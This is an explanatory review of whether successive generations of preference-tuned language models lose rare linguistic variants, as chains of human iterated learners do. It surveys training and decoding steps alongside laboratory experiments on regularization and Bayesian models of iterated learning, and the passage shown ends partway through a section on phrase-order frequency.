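# Do successive generations of preference-tuned language models erase minority variants as human iterated learners do?

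## Variants, generations and the steps of model training

Most languages offer more than one way to say the same thing. Linguists call the competing forms variants. Two synonyms can be variants, as can two plural endings that are interchangeable in the same context. Some variants are much rarer than their competitors, and the rare ones do not always last. When people learn a small invented language one after another, each from the previous person's output, an unpredictable mixture of forms tends to give way to a rule. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now learn partly from text that earlier models wrote, and developers adjust many of them towards answers that people prefer. Researchers have long asked what happens to the minority form in chains of people, and the same question applies to a series of models.

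### A form used one time in ten

*Atypical birdsong and artificial languages* gives the example of *mouth*, *oral cavity*, *trap*, *gob* and *piehole*, which are all English terms for the same part of the face. People use *oral cavity* and *gob* in different situations, and variation in language typically follows patterns of this kind. Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, describe how speakers in Glasgow pronounce the last sound of *cat* either as a *t* or as a catch in the throat. The catch is more common in informal speech, among working-class speakers and among the young. Variation without such a pattern is rare or absent in natural language, so experimenters who want to study it have to invent it.

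Suppose a body of text calls the same piece of furniture *sofa* nine times in ten and *couch* once in ten, and nothing in the context predicts which word will appear. *Couch* is the minority variant. A learner who says *couch* about once in ten is probability matching. A learner who makes the mixture more predictable is regularizing. One way to regularize is to drop *couch*. Another is to use *couch* only for leather ones and *sofa* for the rest. If a tenth of the furniture is leather, *couch* still makes up a tenth of the output, so counting the words would not reveal the change.

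For this reason Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith (2017), in *The cognitive roots of regularization in language*, define regularization as a fall in entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

An even split between two forms has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split about 0.47, and a single form 0. Conditional entropy is calculated by finding the entropy within each context and then averaging the results. In the leather case, the overall entropy stays at 0.47 bits while the conditional entropy drops to zero. Entropy also falls when a learner regularizes the "wrong" way, keeping *couch* and dropping *sofa*. Average frequencies can hide this because learners who regularize in opposite directions cancel out.

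Iterated learning is learning from someone who learned in the same way. In one experiment, Smith and colleagues put 50 adults into ten chains of five. The first person in each chain saw pictures of animals with sentences such as *glim cow fip*, in which either *fip* or *tay* marked the plural, one twice as often as the other. After training, each person typed descriptions of the same pictures, and those descriptions became the next person's training sentences. Each learner in a chain is a learner generation, and the limited sample that passes from one learner to the next is the bottleneck.

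### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it better predicts each next token in a very large body of text. A network that fitted the furniture text perfectly would give *sofa* a probability of 0.9 and *couch* 0.1, because that split minimises its average prediction error. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text and, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes, "does not answer you".

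The scale is easiest to see in models whose makers publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models, four of which share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. The team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data for pretraining. Synthetic data is training text that a model or other program generated, including rewrites of human text.

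All training after pretraining is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate good responses to example prompts. People don't always write these responses. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, for example, includes synthetic examples with long passages of step-by-step reasoning.

Preference tuning uses comparisons in which a person, or a model standing in for one, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, developers use thousands of these judgements to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people will like. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable while keeping the language model from drifting too far.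 Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. With either method, a rater who finds *sofa* slightly more proper than *couch* could influence the model.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as training in which a fixed, rule-based checker replaces the learned reward model. The checker tests, for example, whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests. It does not reward one furniture word over another, but this kind of training can still narrow what a model produces. When the K2 Team applied its mathematics recipe to its smallest model, the model underwent entropy collapse, in which the output probabilities become concentrated on a few choices. The team then switched to alternating mathematics with coding.

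Not every model goes through all of these stages or follows this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the checkpoints that developers have released. OLMo 2 went through fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning; Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO; and one branch of Olmo 3 went through reinforcement learning without fine-tuning. The largest K2-Horizon model had no preference stage. Two smaller K2-Horizon models had a brief one, but its pairs came from the models' own repetitive loops and were used to stop the looping, so they hardly reflect human taste. A result about preference tuning therefore does not automatically apply to every model.

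### From probabilities to words

A trained model outputs probabilities, and a further step called decoding turns them into text. The simplest decoding rule is to draw each token at random according to its probability, so *couch* turns up one time in ten.

Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model samples a word. With temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the share of *couch* falls from 10% to about 1.2%, and at T = 2 it rises to 25%. As T approaches zero, the share of *sofa* approaches 100%.

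Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, after rescaling those probabilities to sum to one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) defined it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. With p = 0.95, the set contains both *sofa* and *couch*. With p = 0.9, *sofa* reaches the threshold by itself, so *couch* cannot appear, even though the network still gives it a probability of 0.1. The rule acts on single tokens, so a variant that is a different sentence pattern, spread over many small choices, will not be removed as cleanly. Holtzman and colleagues excluded the less probable tokens because sampling from the full distribution of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced incoherent text, which they traced to tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens. Always choosing the most probable text produced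 loops.

Users of some current models cannot change the temperature or top-p. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, a request with a non-default value for either setting returns an error. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave both out. The earlier Claude Fable 5 allows a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.99 or more, according to AWS's model page, *Claude Fable 5*. Those values would have little effect on a variant with a 10% share. But an outside researcher who suspects that a form has gone missing cannot raise the temperature to look for it, and has to draw more samples or change the prompt.

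### What "erased" can mean

A claim that a model has erased a variant could mean any of three things, and they call for different tests.

In the weakest sense of erasure, a variant has become rare in default output. For example, a model asked for a thousand descriptions of a living room, with no hint about vocabulary, might use *couch* in 1% of them, where earlier models used it in 10%. This matters a good deal in practice because default output makes up most of the model text that people read and that ends up back on the web.

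A stronger claim is that the variant is never sampled. If *couch* has a true rate of 1%, a hundred samples will miss it about 37% of the time, and it takes roughly 300 to bring that risk below 5%. The formula that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so under plain sampling "never" can only mean that the variant did not appear in the samples drawn. A truncation rule such as nucleus sampling can set that probability to zero, making "never" literally true. One professional prompt writer interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run the same prompts by hand hundreds of times to find rare behaviour.

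The strongest claim is that nobody can elicit the variant even on request. A model told to write *couch* can copy the word from the prompt, so a fairer test would ask for another everyday word for a sofa, or for a paragraph in a dialect without giving examples of the dialect. A model may stop using a form by default while its weights still carry it, just as people understand many words they never say, so only a failure to elicit the form suggests that the knowledge is gone.

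### One model or many

If ten models together write *couch* 10% of the time and *sofa* otherwise, each model might mix the two words in that proportion, or nine might always write *sofa* and the tenth always *couch*. In the second case, a user of any one model sees no variation, and the minority variant depends on a single product staying in use. Smith and colleagues made the same distinction for people by measuring entropy both across a whole group and within each speaker.

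Current models seem to produce little variation, either within a single model or between models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. They scored the similarity of each pair of responses with embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly reports that one scientific hypothesis from each of ten models gives not much more variety than ten from one model.

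However, these numbers measure how similar the ideas are. Two answers that differ only in *sofa* and *couch* would score as almost identical, so a high score doesn't show whether a minority word or construction has survived. A top-p of 0.9 is also just low enough to exclude the less likely token when two tokens split exactly 90/10.

### A chain of people and a series of models

"Generation" means rather different things in the two settings.

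| | Chain of people (Smith and colleagues) | Series of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns | A new adult each time | A new network, or an earlier one that developers train further |
| From how much data | 36 plural sentences, after the first link all from the previous person | Up to trillions of tokens, from people and from models |
| Starting from what | Fluent English, and whatever that person expects of a language | Random weights, or the weights that earlier training left |
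| With what selection | None: all the descriptions go to the next person | Filters, raters, reward models and checking programs |

The 36 sentences were 18 different ones, each shown twice. A 10% variant would occur about twice in a sample that small and could easily disappear by chance. Pretraining corpora are so large that this seems very unlikely for a common word like *couch*, though a regional construction that fits only a few contexts may still be scarce. The data also come from different sources. A person in the chain sees only what the previous person typed, so a marker that nobody types is gone unless someone reinvents it, whereas a model that is also trained on human text can relearn a lost form.

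A language model can inherit from earlier models through text, weights or both. The K2 Team started pretraining from freshly initialized networks, so anything its models inherited came through the data. A developer who resumes training from an existing model passes on its tendencies directly, which has no equivalent in laboratory chains of people. Selection is perhaps the biggest difference between model training and the human experiment. Developers of language models choose at nearly every stage which text to keep and which answers to reinforce, whereas nobody in the experiment judged whether *fip* sounded better than *tay*.

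The comparison between people and models therefore comes apart into four questions:

1. Does sampling lose variants? A finite sample may contain no *couch* by chance, and a decoding rule may shut it out by design.
2. Does the learner's bias lose them? A person or a network may produce less *couch* than the data contained because it leans towards regular systems. For people there is a mathematical theory, built on Bayesian learners, of where such leanings take a chain.
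3. Does reward lose them? Raters or a reward model may favour answers with *sofa*, and how far the model then shifts depends on the strength of the penalty that holds it near its starting point.
4. Do these losses compound? Purely as arithmetic, a process that removes a tenth of the minority share in each round takes *couch* from 10% to 9% at first, which hardly anyone would notice, and to about 1.2% after twenty rounds. If half of the data in every round were fresh human text with the original mixture, the same process would level off at about 8%.

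## How individual people learn inconsistent language

Adults who learn a mixture of two interchangeable forms mostly reproduce it in roughly the proportions they heard. Children mostly settle on a rule, and adults start to do so too when the mixture is complicated enough. Both findings concern people learning alone, before anyone passes the language on. Researchers can easily miss both if they look only at averages.

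### A child who signed more regularly than his parents

Simon (a pseudonym) was a deaf child whose deaf parents had both learned American Sign Language (ASL) after the age of 15. His parents were his only source of ASL. People who learn a language that late often use its grammatical markers unpredictably, even after many years. Simon's parents used the required ASL forms for describing motion about 70% of the time.

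Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When learners surpass their models*, compared seven-year-old Simon with his parents and with eight children of native signers. Simon signed far more regularly than his parents, and he did as well as the eight children on most of the grammatical forms tested.

Simon's handshape for vehicles counts against the possibility that he learned the correct forms from a fluent signer. ASL signers can show a moving object with a handshape that stands for its type, and Simon's parents usually chose a handshape for vehicles that is not typical of ASL. *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (Hudson Kam and Newport, 2009) recounts that Simon used their handshape consistently. He had made a rule out of his parents' most frequent form even though it was wrong. He did not fully regularize the wider system of handshapes, which is complicated enough that children with fluent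 parents also learn it late.

Simon is a single case, and nobody could control what he saw. For that, researchers have to invent a language.

### With two options, adults match and children choose

Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, taught 40 adults a language of 51 made-up words. Over six sessions the adults watched short videos and heard a sentence describing each scene, with no explanation of the grammar. The language's determiners, small words like *the*, came after the noun. A control group heard a determiner after every noun. The other groups heard one unpredictably, after 45%, 60% or 75% of nouns.

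When the adults described new scenes, each group used determiners about as often as it had heard them. Of the 27 adults who had heard unpredictable determiners and knew enough words to take the test, 23 used them inconsistently and four followed an all-or-nothing rule. There was a faint pattern in the 45% group, where adults used determiners about 21 percentage points more often the second time they named an object than the first. This loosely resembles the way English speakers switch from *a dog* to *the dog*.

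For children, Hudson Kam and Newport cut the language to 17 words and acted out the sentences with toys. They tested 30 children, most aged five to seven, and 16 adults with this version. They counted a person as following a rule if at most one of that person's noun phrases broke it.

| What followed the noun in the sentences they heard | Children who followed a rule | Adults who followed a rule |
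|---|---|---|
| The main determiner, always | 7 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| The main determiner 60%, nothing 40% | 5 of 7 | 2 of 4 |
| The main determiner 60%, two others 20% each | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| The main determiner 60%, four others 10% each | 6 of 7 | 0 of 4 |

With inconsistent input, 19 of 22 children followed a rule, compared with 2 of 12 adults. The adult groups are very small, but the larger 2005 experiment found a difference in the same direction.

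The children chose different rules. Eight always used the main determiner, eight never used any determiner, and one always used one of the rarer determiners. Two made up their own rules. One put the determiner after objects but never after subjects, and the other used a blend of two rare determiners, but only in sentences with both a subject and an object. Nothing in the input suggested either pattern.

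On average, the children and the adults did not differ reliably in how often they used the main determiner, because the children's opposite rules cancelled out. The difference between the two groups appeared only in the individual records.

Some of the children who dropped the determiner may have been using the majority form, because the experimenter had also taught them the nouns without determiners in vocabulary lessons. Counting those lessons, Hudson Kam and Newport put the true rate of determiners in the 60% condition at only 35%. A child who never says a determiner may also not have learned it. Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2022), in *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input*, avoided that doubt by having two spoken determiners compete, and they too report that children make inconsistent forms more consistent.

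### Sixteen rare competitors

Older experiments with flashing lights suggested that adults do not always match the frequencies they see. If one light flashes 70% of the time and another 30%, adults who have to predict the next flash soon guess the first light about 70% of the time. They are then right only 58% of the time, whereas always guessing the first light would make them right 70% of the time. But when the second light is replaced by two lights that each flash 15% of the time, people guess the first light more than 70% of the time.

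Hudson Kam and Newport tried the same thing with the 51-word language and 60 new adults. Everyone heard the main determiner after 60% of nouns. One group heard no determiner after the other 40%. For the remaining groups, two, four, eight or sixteen competing determiners split that 40%, so with sixteen, each followed 2.5% of nouns.

The group with no competitors matched its input, as before. The more competitors there were, the more people relied on the main determiner. With sixteen, they used it almost 90% of the time, and the competitors' combined share fell to little more than 10%, from the 40% it had in every group's input. Many people also kept one or two rare determiners and ignored the rest, and different people kept different ones. A form could therefore vanish from most people's speech while someone in the group still used it.

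To test whether a determiner with a 2.5% share is simply too rare to learn, the experimenters taught 11 further adults a language with the same eighteen determiners (two main ones, one for each large class of nouns, and sixteen rare ones) at almost exactly the same frequencies, but with each rare determiner used only with one particular noun, which it always followed. These adults learned the rare forms well. About 16% of their noun phrases departed from the input, compared with 44% for the adults who had heard sixteen unpredictable competitors, and they showed no particular tendency to use the common determiners with the wrong nouns.

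Rarity alone therefore doesn't drive a form out, at least over a few days of learning; the form must also be interchangeable with others. Speakers can use a noun as a cue to its determiner if the noun always takes the same one, but they have no such cue when sixteen determiners are interchangeable.

It is unclear how often adults meet that many competing forms outside a laboratory. Hudson Kam and Newport mention that Tok Pisin, a language that grew out of contact between speakers of different languages in Papua New Guinea, once had five competing ways to mark an action as continuing. Adults in their experiment who heard about that many forms used the main one only slightly more often than they had heard it. Hudson Kam and Newport therefore doubt that adults do most of the regularizing when a new language forms.

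### Marbles and words

Sixteen competing words are a lot for a learner to keep track of, and people may also treat words differently from other things that vary. Ferdinand and colleagues designed an online experiment with 512 adults in the United States to separate these two influences.

In the marble tasks, people watched marbles of two colours come out of a container ten times, in a ratio between 5:5 and 10:0. They then clicked on colours to show what another ten draws might look like. In the word tasks, an unfamiliar gadget replaced the container and two invented words, such as *buv* and *kal*, replaced the colours. Some people saw a single container or gadget. Others saw six, each with its own ratio and pair of colours or words, in a shuffled sequence of 60 trials. The researchers measured how far the entropy of each person's choices fell below the entropy of what that person had seen.

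| Task | People | Average fall in entropy | Share of variation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marbles, one container | 192 | 0.01 bits (no reliable change) | about none |
| Marbles, six containers | 64 | 0.17 bits | 26% |
| Words, one object | 192 | 0.19 bits | 28% |
| Words, six objects | 64 | 0.36 bits | 53% |

Increasing the number of items from one to six removed about a quarter of the variation, for both marbles and words. Switching from marbles to words removed about another 27%, whether people had one item or six. Neither effect changed the size of the other, so Ferdinand and colleagues attribute them to separate causes. The first is cognitive load, meaning how much a person has to handle at once, and the second is a tendency that language triggers.

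The six-item tasks took about eleven and a half minutes and the one-item tasks less than four, so fatigue or distraction could explain part of the load effect. Participants watching marbles may also have been saying "orange" and "blue" to themselves, which would make the marble tasks partly linguistic.

Almost none of this shows up in the average frequency of the majority form, which did not rise in any of the four tasks and fell slightly in the marble tasks. People made 570 sets of ten choices that were more regular than what they had seen, and in 150 of those they favoured the minority form. The figure of 150 somewhat overstates how often this happened, because it includes 5:5 splits, for which the researchers had to label one of the two forms the minority at random.

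Participants also varied a great deal within each task. With six named objects, 42 of the 64 people regularized, 14 matched the proportions and 8 made the mixture more variable. With six containers of marbles, 30 regularized, 15 matched and 19 made the mixture more variable. A typical regularizer kept the majority form for four or five items and the minority form for one or two, and nobody favoured the minority form for all six. People were slightly more likely to keep a minority form when it appeared early in the sequence, but some chose it even when it had appeared only at the end.

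### Why learners regularize

Elissa Newport proposed the best-known explanation, the "less is more" hypothesis, in 1990. It holds that children have more limited memories than adults, so they store or recall fewer of the rare and inconsistent forms and overuse the common ones. Adults should do the same when there is more material than they can manage, which fits the results with sixteen determiners and in the six-item tasks.

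However, "memory" covers both taking information in and retrieving it, and the evidence for the two differs. After making their choices, the people in the marble and word experiment moved a slider to estimate the ratio they had originally seen. Their estimates were noisier when there were six items, but they were not more regular than the true ratio in any of the four tasks. So people knew roughly how mixed the input was, even though they produced something more regular. Ferdinand and colleagues also cite work by the psychologist Amy Perfors, who tried seven ways of burdening adults while they learned an artificial language and found no effect on regularization. In an earlier experiment they cite, adults regularized more when the words were harder to retrieve.

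Children show a similar gap between what they say and what they know. In Schwab, Lew-Williams and Goldberg (2018), *When regularization gets it wrong*, children simplified a system of two markers when they had to produce it, but selected both equally often when the experimenter offered them a choice. Many of the children in the 2009 determiner experiment never used the rare determiners, but their sentence ratings suggest that they recognized these determiners. The evidence is mixed, though. In the 2005 experiment, children who had heard the determiner 60% of the time rated sentences without it no better than sentences with it in the wrong place, even though they had never heard it there.

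Difficulty of retrieval is the strongest version of the memory account, but it can't fully explain why people remove variation. In the one-object word task, people had only two words to choose between, and both were on the screen for them to click, so they didn't have to recall either one. They still removed 28% of the variation, while people who saw one container of marbles removed practically none.

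Another explanation is that regularization depends on what learners assume about the speaker. Someone who draws marbles from a bag has no reason to expect the colours to follow a rule, but someone who hears a person call the same object *buv* and then *kal* may reasonably suspect a slip or decide that the difference doesn't matter. This account is pragmatic, since it concerns what people infer from the situation in which others use language. Some experiments support it directly. Perfors found that adults regularize more when they believe typing errors could have caused the variation. In other experiments, adults regularized more when they used the new language to communicate with someone, or even just wrongly believed they were doing so.

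This account would explain the difference between words and marbles, although Ferdinand and colleagues did not test what their participants assumed. It explains less well why people regularize with six containers of marbles but not with one, because marbles have no intentions in either case.

Adults seem to resist unpredictability more than complexity, at least with words. Learners might also have a general preference for simple systems, meaning those that take fewer rules to describe. Smith and colleagues report that adults who hear variable word order favour orders in which every kind of modifier comes on the same side of the noun, which takes one rule instead of several, and that children do so more strongly. But a preference this general should have affected the single container of marbles, where "always blue" was the simplest possible answer and people went on mixing the colours. Adults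 also learned sixteen determiners that each belonged to a different noun, which takes a much longer description than using the main determiners throughout.

None of these explanations covers all of the results, but they are compatible. A learner could expect speakers to be consistent and also have trouble retrieving rare forms. The evidence that much of the loss occurs in production matters most for what happens to minority variants, because the next learner in a chain learns only from the previous learner's output.

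Researchers disagree about whether children differ from adults in kind or only in degree. Smith and colleagues think the difference is one of degree. Adults regularize more when the input is complex or when they can attribute the variation to mistakes, and children regularize less when the new grammatical words come with familiar English vocabulary. Hudson Kam and Newport suspect that there is also a difference in kind. In their first 2009 experiment, all five adults who invented rules attached particular determiners to particular nouns, while the three children who invented rules used broader categories, such as subject and object. Eight people are too few to give strong evidence for a difference in kind, and the children may have been following a cruder rule, such as "put it after the last noun".

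### From one learner to a chain

Knowing how much each learner regularizes is not enough to predict where a chain of such learners will end up. Ferdinand and colleagues showed this by calculation from their own data. For each mixture from 0:10 to 10:0, they worked out how often a person who saw it went on to produce each of the eleven possible mixtures. These probabilities form a table, Q. If s lists the chances that a chain is currently at each mixture, then multiplying s by Q gives the chances after one more learner. Over many learners the chances settle down to a distribution that no longer changes:

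s = sQ

After one learner, entropy falls by almost the same amount for six containers of marbles (0.17 bits) as for one named object (0.19 bits). In the long run, however, the marble chain would be completely regular about 40% of the time and keep an average of 0.43 bits of entropy, while the word chain would be completely regular about 80% of the time and keep 0.16 bits.

The main reason is that people were more willing to bring back a missing marble colour than a missing word. Nobody who saw an object get the same word ten times out of ten chose the other word afterwards, whereas people in the marble task sometimes chose a colour they had not seen, so their chains kept moving away from complete regularity. A larger fall in variation after one learner does not always lead to a more regular chain. Naming six objects produced the largest fall, but that chain would settle at 0.24 bits, which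 is less regular than the chain with a single named object.

These figures also depend on the fact that the missing form was always there to click, which made it easy to bring back.

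## What happens to minority variants in chains of human learners

Predicting where a chain of people will settle normally requires measuring how people respond to every mixture of variants they might hear. For one idealized kind of learner, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved the outcome without such measurements in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. A long enough chain of these learners loses all trace of its starting language and ends up reflecting what the learners expected before they heard any language.

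### Where a chain of ideal learners ends up

The learners in the proof follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence. Each learner starts with a prior, P(h), for every language h that the previous speaker might be using. The learner then hears some data, d, and works out a posterior, the updated probability of each language:

P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d|h) is the chance that a speaker of h would produce those data, and P(d) is the average of that chance over all the languages, weighted by the prior. The learner settles on one language, and what the learner says in it becomes the next learner's data.

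Suppose there are only two languages. In one, people say *sofa* nine times in ten and *couch* once, and in the other the proportions are reversed. Every learner starts with a 60% prior on the *sofa* language and hears just two words.

| Words heard | Chance from a *sofa* speaker | Chance from a *couch* speaker | Posterior for the *sofa* language |
|---|---|---|---|
| *sofa*, *sofa* | 81% | 1% | 99.2% |
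| One of each | 18% | 18% | 60% |
| *couch*, *couch* | 1% | 81% | 1.8% |

The outcome depends on how learners choose a language from the posterior. A sampler picks each language with probability equal to its posterior, so a sampler who hears one of each word chooses the *sofa* language 60% of the time. In a chain of samplers, a learner taught by a *sofa* speaker adopts the *couch* language 8.8% of the time, and one taught by a *couch* speaker adopts the *sofa* language 13.3% of the time. The long-run share of *sofa* speakers is therefore 13.3 / (13.3 + 8.8), or 60%, the same as the prior.

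The same thing happens with any set of languages. Suppose that the current speaker uses each language h with a probability of exactly P(h). The next learner then hears the data d with probability P(d), the same quantity that appears at the bottom of Bayes' rule. To find the chance that this learner samples h, multiply P(d) by the posterior and add up over everything the learner might hear:

Σ P(h|d) P(d) = Σ P(d|h) P(h) = P(h)

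The last step works because the probabilities of everything a speaker of h might say add up to one. So if one learner's choice follows the prior, the next learner's does too. By a standard result about Markov chains, the chain also approaches the prior from any starting point, provided that it can get from any language to any other and does not just alternate between them.

The amount of data each learner hears affects only how quickly the chain converges to the prior. With two words per learner, the remaining distance from the prior halves about every three learners. With ten words, halving it takes about 330 learners, because they rarely mistake one language for the other.

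Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a language. Limited memory, experience from outside language and general habits of learning can all contribute to the prior, which need not be a conscious belief or an inborn rule of grammar.

### Learners who pick the likeliest language

A maximizer always picks the language with the highest posterior. In the example, a learner who hears one of each word therefore always chooses the *sofa* language, whose posterior is 60% against 40%. Only 1% of the people who learn from a *sofa* speaker switch, compared with 19% of those who learn from a *couch* speaker, so the *sofa* language has a long-run share of 95%. The strength of the initial bias hardly matters, because any prior for the *sofa* language from just above 50% to just below 99% gives the same share.

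Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths found this sort of exaggeration in 2007. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* says that if they are right, the strength of a bias in learners may be unrelated to how strongly it shows up across the world's languages.

Maximizing does not always exaggerate the prior. If each learner heard one word instead of two, there would be no ties for the prior to break, and the same maximizers would divide evenly between the two languages. Griffiths and Kalish likewise found that the outcome for maximizers, unlike samplers, depends on the amount and accuracy of the data passed from one learner to the next.

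Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths also studied rules in between, in which a learner raises the posterior to a power r before choosing:

P(choose h) ∝ P(h|d)^r

At r = 1 the learner samples, and as r grows it approaches maximizing. In the two-word example, the long-run share of the *sofa* language rises from 60% at r = 1 to 67% at r = 2 and 85% at r = 5. Temperature sharpens a language model's output by the same formula, with 1/T in place of r, but it acts on the choice of the next token rather than of a whole language.

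### Estimating a mixture

Learners outside this example don't choose between two ready-made languages. They have to estimate how often people use each form. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, modelled a learner who hears a word x times out of N, with a single competitor the rest of the time, and estimates its underlying rate, θ. The learner starts from a symmetric Beta prior:

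P(θ) ∝ θ^(α/2 − 1) (1 − θ)^(α/2 − 1)

The number α/2 sets the shape of the prior. When α/2 is 1, the prior is flat and every rate is equally plausible. Above 1, the prior peaks in the middle, so the learner expects something like an even mixture. Below 1, it is U-shaped, with most of the probability near 0 and 1, so the learner expects people to use one word nearly all the time but doesn't know which. The learner begins as if each word had already turned up α/2 times, and the average estimate after hearing the data is (x + α/2) / (N + α).

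The following table applies this to *couch*, heard one time in ten. Reali and Griffiths estimated the first and last values of α/2 from people's behaviour.

| α/2 | What the learner expects | Average estimate for *couch* | Long-run chance that a sampler says the same word ten times out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | Nearly always one word | 10.2% | 93% |
| 1 | Any rate | 16.7% | 18% |
| 4.38 | A fairly even mixture | 28.7% | 3% |

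The learner in the first row has an extreme prior but looks like a probability matcher, because the prior carries only about a twentieth of the weight of one observation and ten observed words outweigh it. The prior does affect how widely individual learners scatter around the average. A sampler with this prior who has heard *couch* once in ten words will leave it out of the next ten 47% of the time, compared with 35% for a learner who uses it with a probability of exactly 10%. Once *couch* is missing, the next learner has a less than 2% chance of bringing it back.

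A chain of samplers tends towards all-or-nothing use whenever α/2 is below 1. The threshold is lower for learners who always choose the single best estimate. In an earlier paper also called *The evolution of frequency distributions*, Reali and Griffiths (2008) measure θ on a scale where the most probable value equals the average estimate. Those learners end up with all-or-nothing use only if α is below N/(N − 1), so for ten words α/2 must be below about 0.56. Sampling therefore leads to regular languages more readily than maximizing does, the reverse of the two-word example. This is because a sampler may draw a rate very close to zero, while an average estimate always lies some way from the extremes.

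### Names for objects and tosses of a coin

Reali and Griffiths first looked for a bias in people learning alone. Thirty students saw six unfamiliar objects ten times each. Each object had two made-up names, which appeared in a ratio between 0:10 and 5:5. The students then chose between the two names ten times for each object. They chose names that had appeared one, two, three or four times out of ten an average of 0.9, 1.6, 3.6 and 4.7 times, respectively. Only six of the 30 students used just one name for each object.

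Another 50 students did the same task in ten chains of five, with each person's choices setting the ratios for the next. By the fourth learner, every object in every chain had just one name. The sampling model fitted these choices best with an α/2 of 0.026, and it predicted them better than the model in which learners use their average estimate. Reali and Griffiths did not test rules between these two, so the data don't rule out learners who sharpen the posterior a little before they choose.

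Reali and Griffiths ran ten more chains with coins to check whether passing anything along a chain makes it more regular, whatever people expect. Each person watched ten tosses and predicted the results of ten more. The experimenter secretly switched to a coin with two heads or two tails so that the first person in each chain saw a split of nine to one. The rarer outcome became more common in nine of the ten chains, and the predictions moved towards an even split. If chains always removed the rarer outcome, it should have vanished quickly. The best-fitting α/2 was 4.38.

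In the tenth chain, the first person saw nine tails and one head and predicted ten tails. Later participants saw only tails and also made lopsided predictions, perhaps because they had concluded the coin was biased. A model that gave 5% weight to lopsided coins and 95% to nearly fair ones fitted the results better than one with a single Beta prior. A minority outcome can therefore recover in a chain if learners expect both outcomes to occur, as people do with coins but apparently not with two names for one object.

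### How both plural markers survived

Reali and Griffiths showed each object separately, with its own pair of names, so a learner could be consistent only by dropping one name. In *Eliminating unpredictable variation through iterated learning*, Smith and Wonnacott (2010) let learners keep both forms by using them with different nouns. They ran the original version of the *fip* and *tay* experiment, with 50 students in ten chains of five. The starting language had four nouns (*cow*, *pig*, *giraffe* and *rabbit*), and each appeared nine times with one plural marker and three times with the other. Another 15 students learned the starting language without passing it on.

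People who learned the starting language used the two plural markers in about the proportions they had seen. Averaged over the ten chains, the share of the marker that started out more common did not change reliably from the first learner to the fifth. But individual chains diverged, moving towards 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% use of that marker. Each noun accounted for a quarter of the plurals, so these are the shares that result when each noun always takes just one of the markers.

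The conditional entropy of the marker given the noun fell steadily along the chains. After five learners, plural marking was completely predictable in nine of the ten chains. Three of those nine had only one marker left, while the other six kept both. A typical final language used *fip* for cows and pigs and *tay* for rabbits and giraffes.

Some of these patterns could arise by luck, since each person typed only four plurals per noun. Smith and Wonnacott therefore compared each language with 100,000 random ones that used each marker as often as the real one did but assigned the markers to nouns at random. Three of the ten first learners produced a language more orderly than 95% of the random ones. Six of the seven final languages that still had more than one marker also passed this test. Smith and Wonnacott got the same result when they repeated the experiment with 40 people who typed three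 times as many descriptions, so that no learner had to train on duplicated sentences.

Smith and colleagues explain how the patterns build up. The first learner tries to reproduce an even-handed mixture but happens to use *fip* a little too often with *giraffe*. The second learner picks up this tendency and exaggerates it, and after a few more learners it becomes a rule.

Linguists call this kind of variation conditioned because the context determines which form speakers use. Conditioning makes it harder to say whether a variant has been erased. If giraffes always take *tay* and the other three animals always take *fip*, then *tay* still marks a quarter of all plurals, as it did at the start. But *giraffe fip* and *cow tay* have disappeared, and speakers no longer have a choice with any noun. As with the leather couches, we would miss the change if we counted markers across the whole language,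 and one marker would seem to have died out if we looked at only one noun.

### Why common phrases become more fixed

If learners are samplers, the amount they hear should not affect where a chain ends up. English phrases of the form *X and Y* seem to contradict this. Morgan and Levy (2016), in *Frequency-Dependent Regularization in Iterated Learning*, examined 594 such phrases in Google Books. Writers prefer *bread and butter* to *butter and bread* by 99 to 1, but *radio and television* to *television and radio* by only 63 to 37. General tendencies, such as putting the shorter word first, mostly predict mild preferences. The more common a phrase is, the more strongly writers prefer one order.

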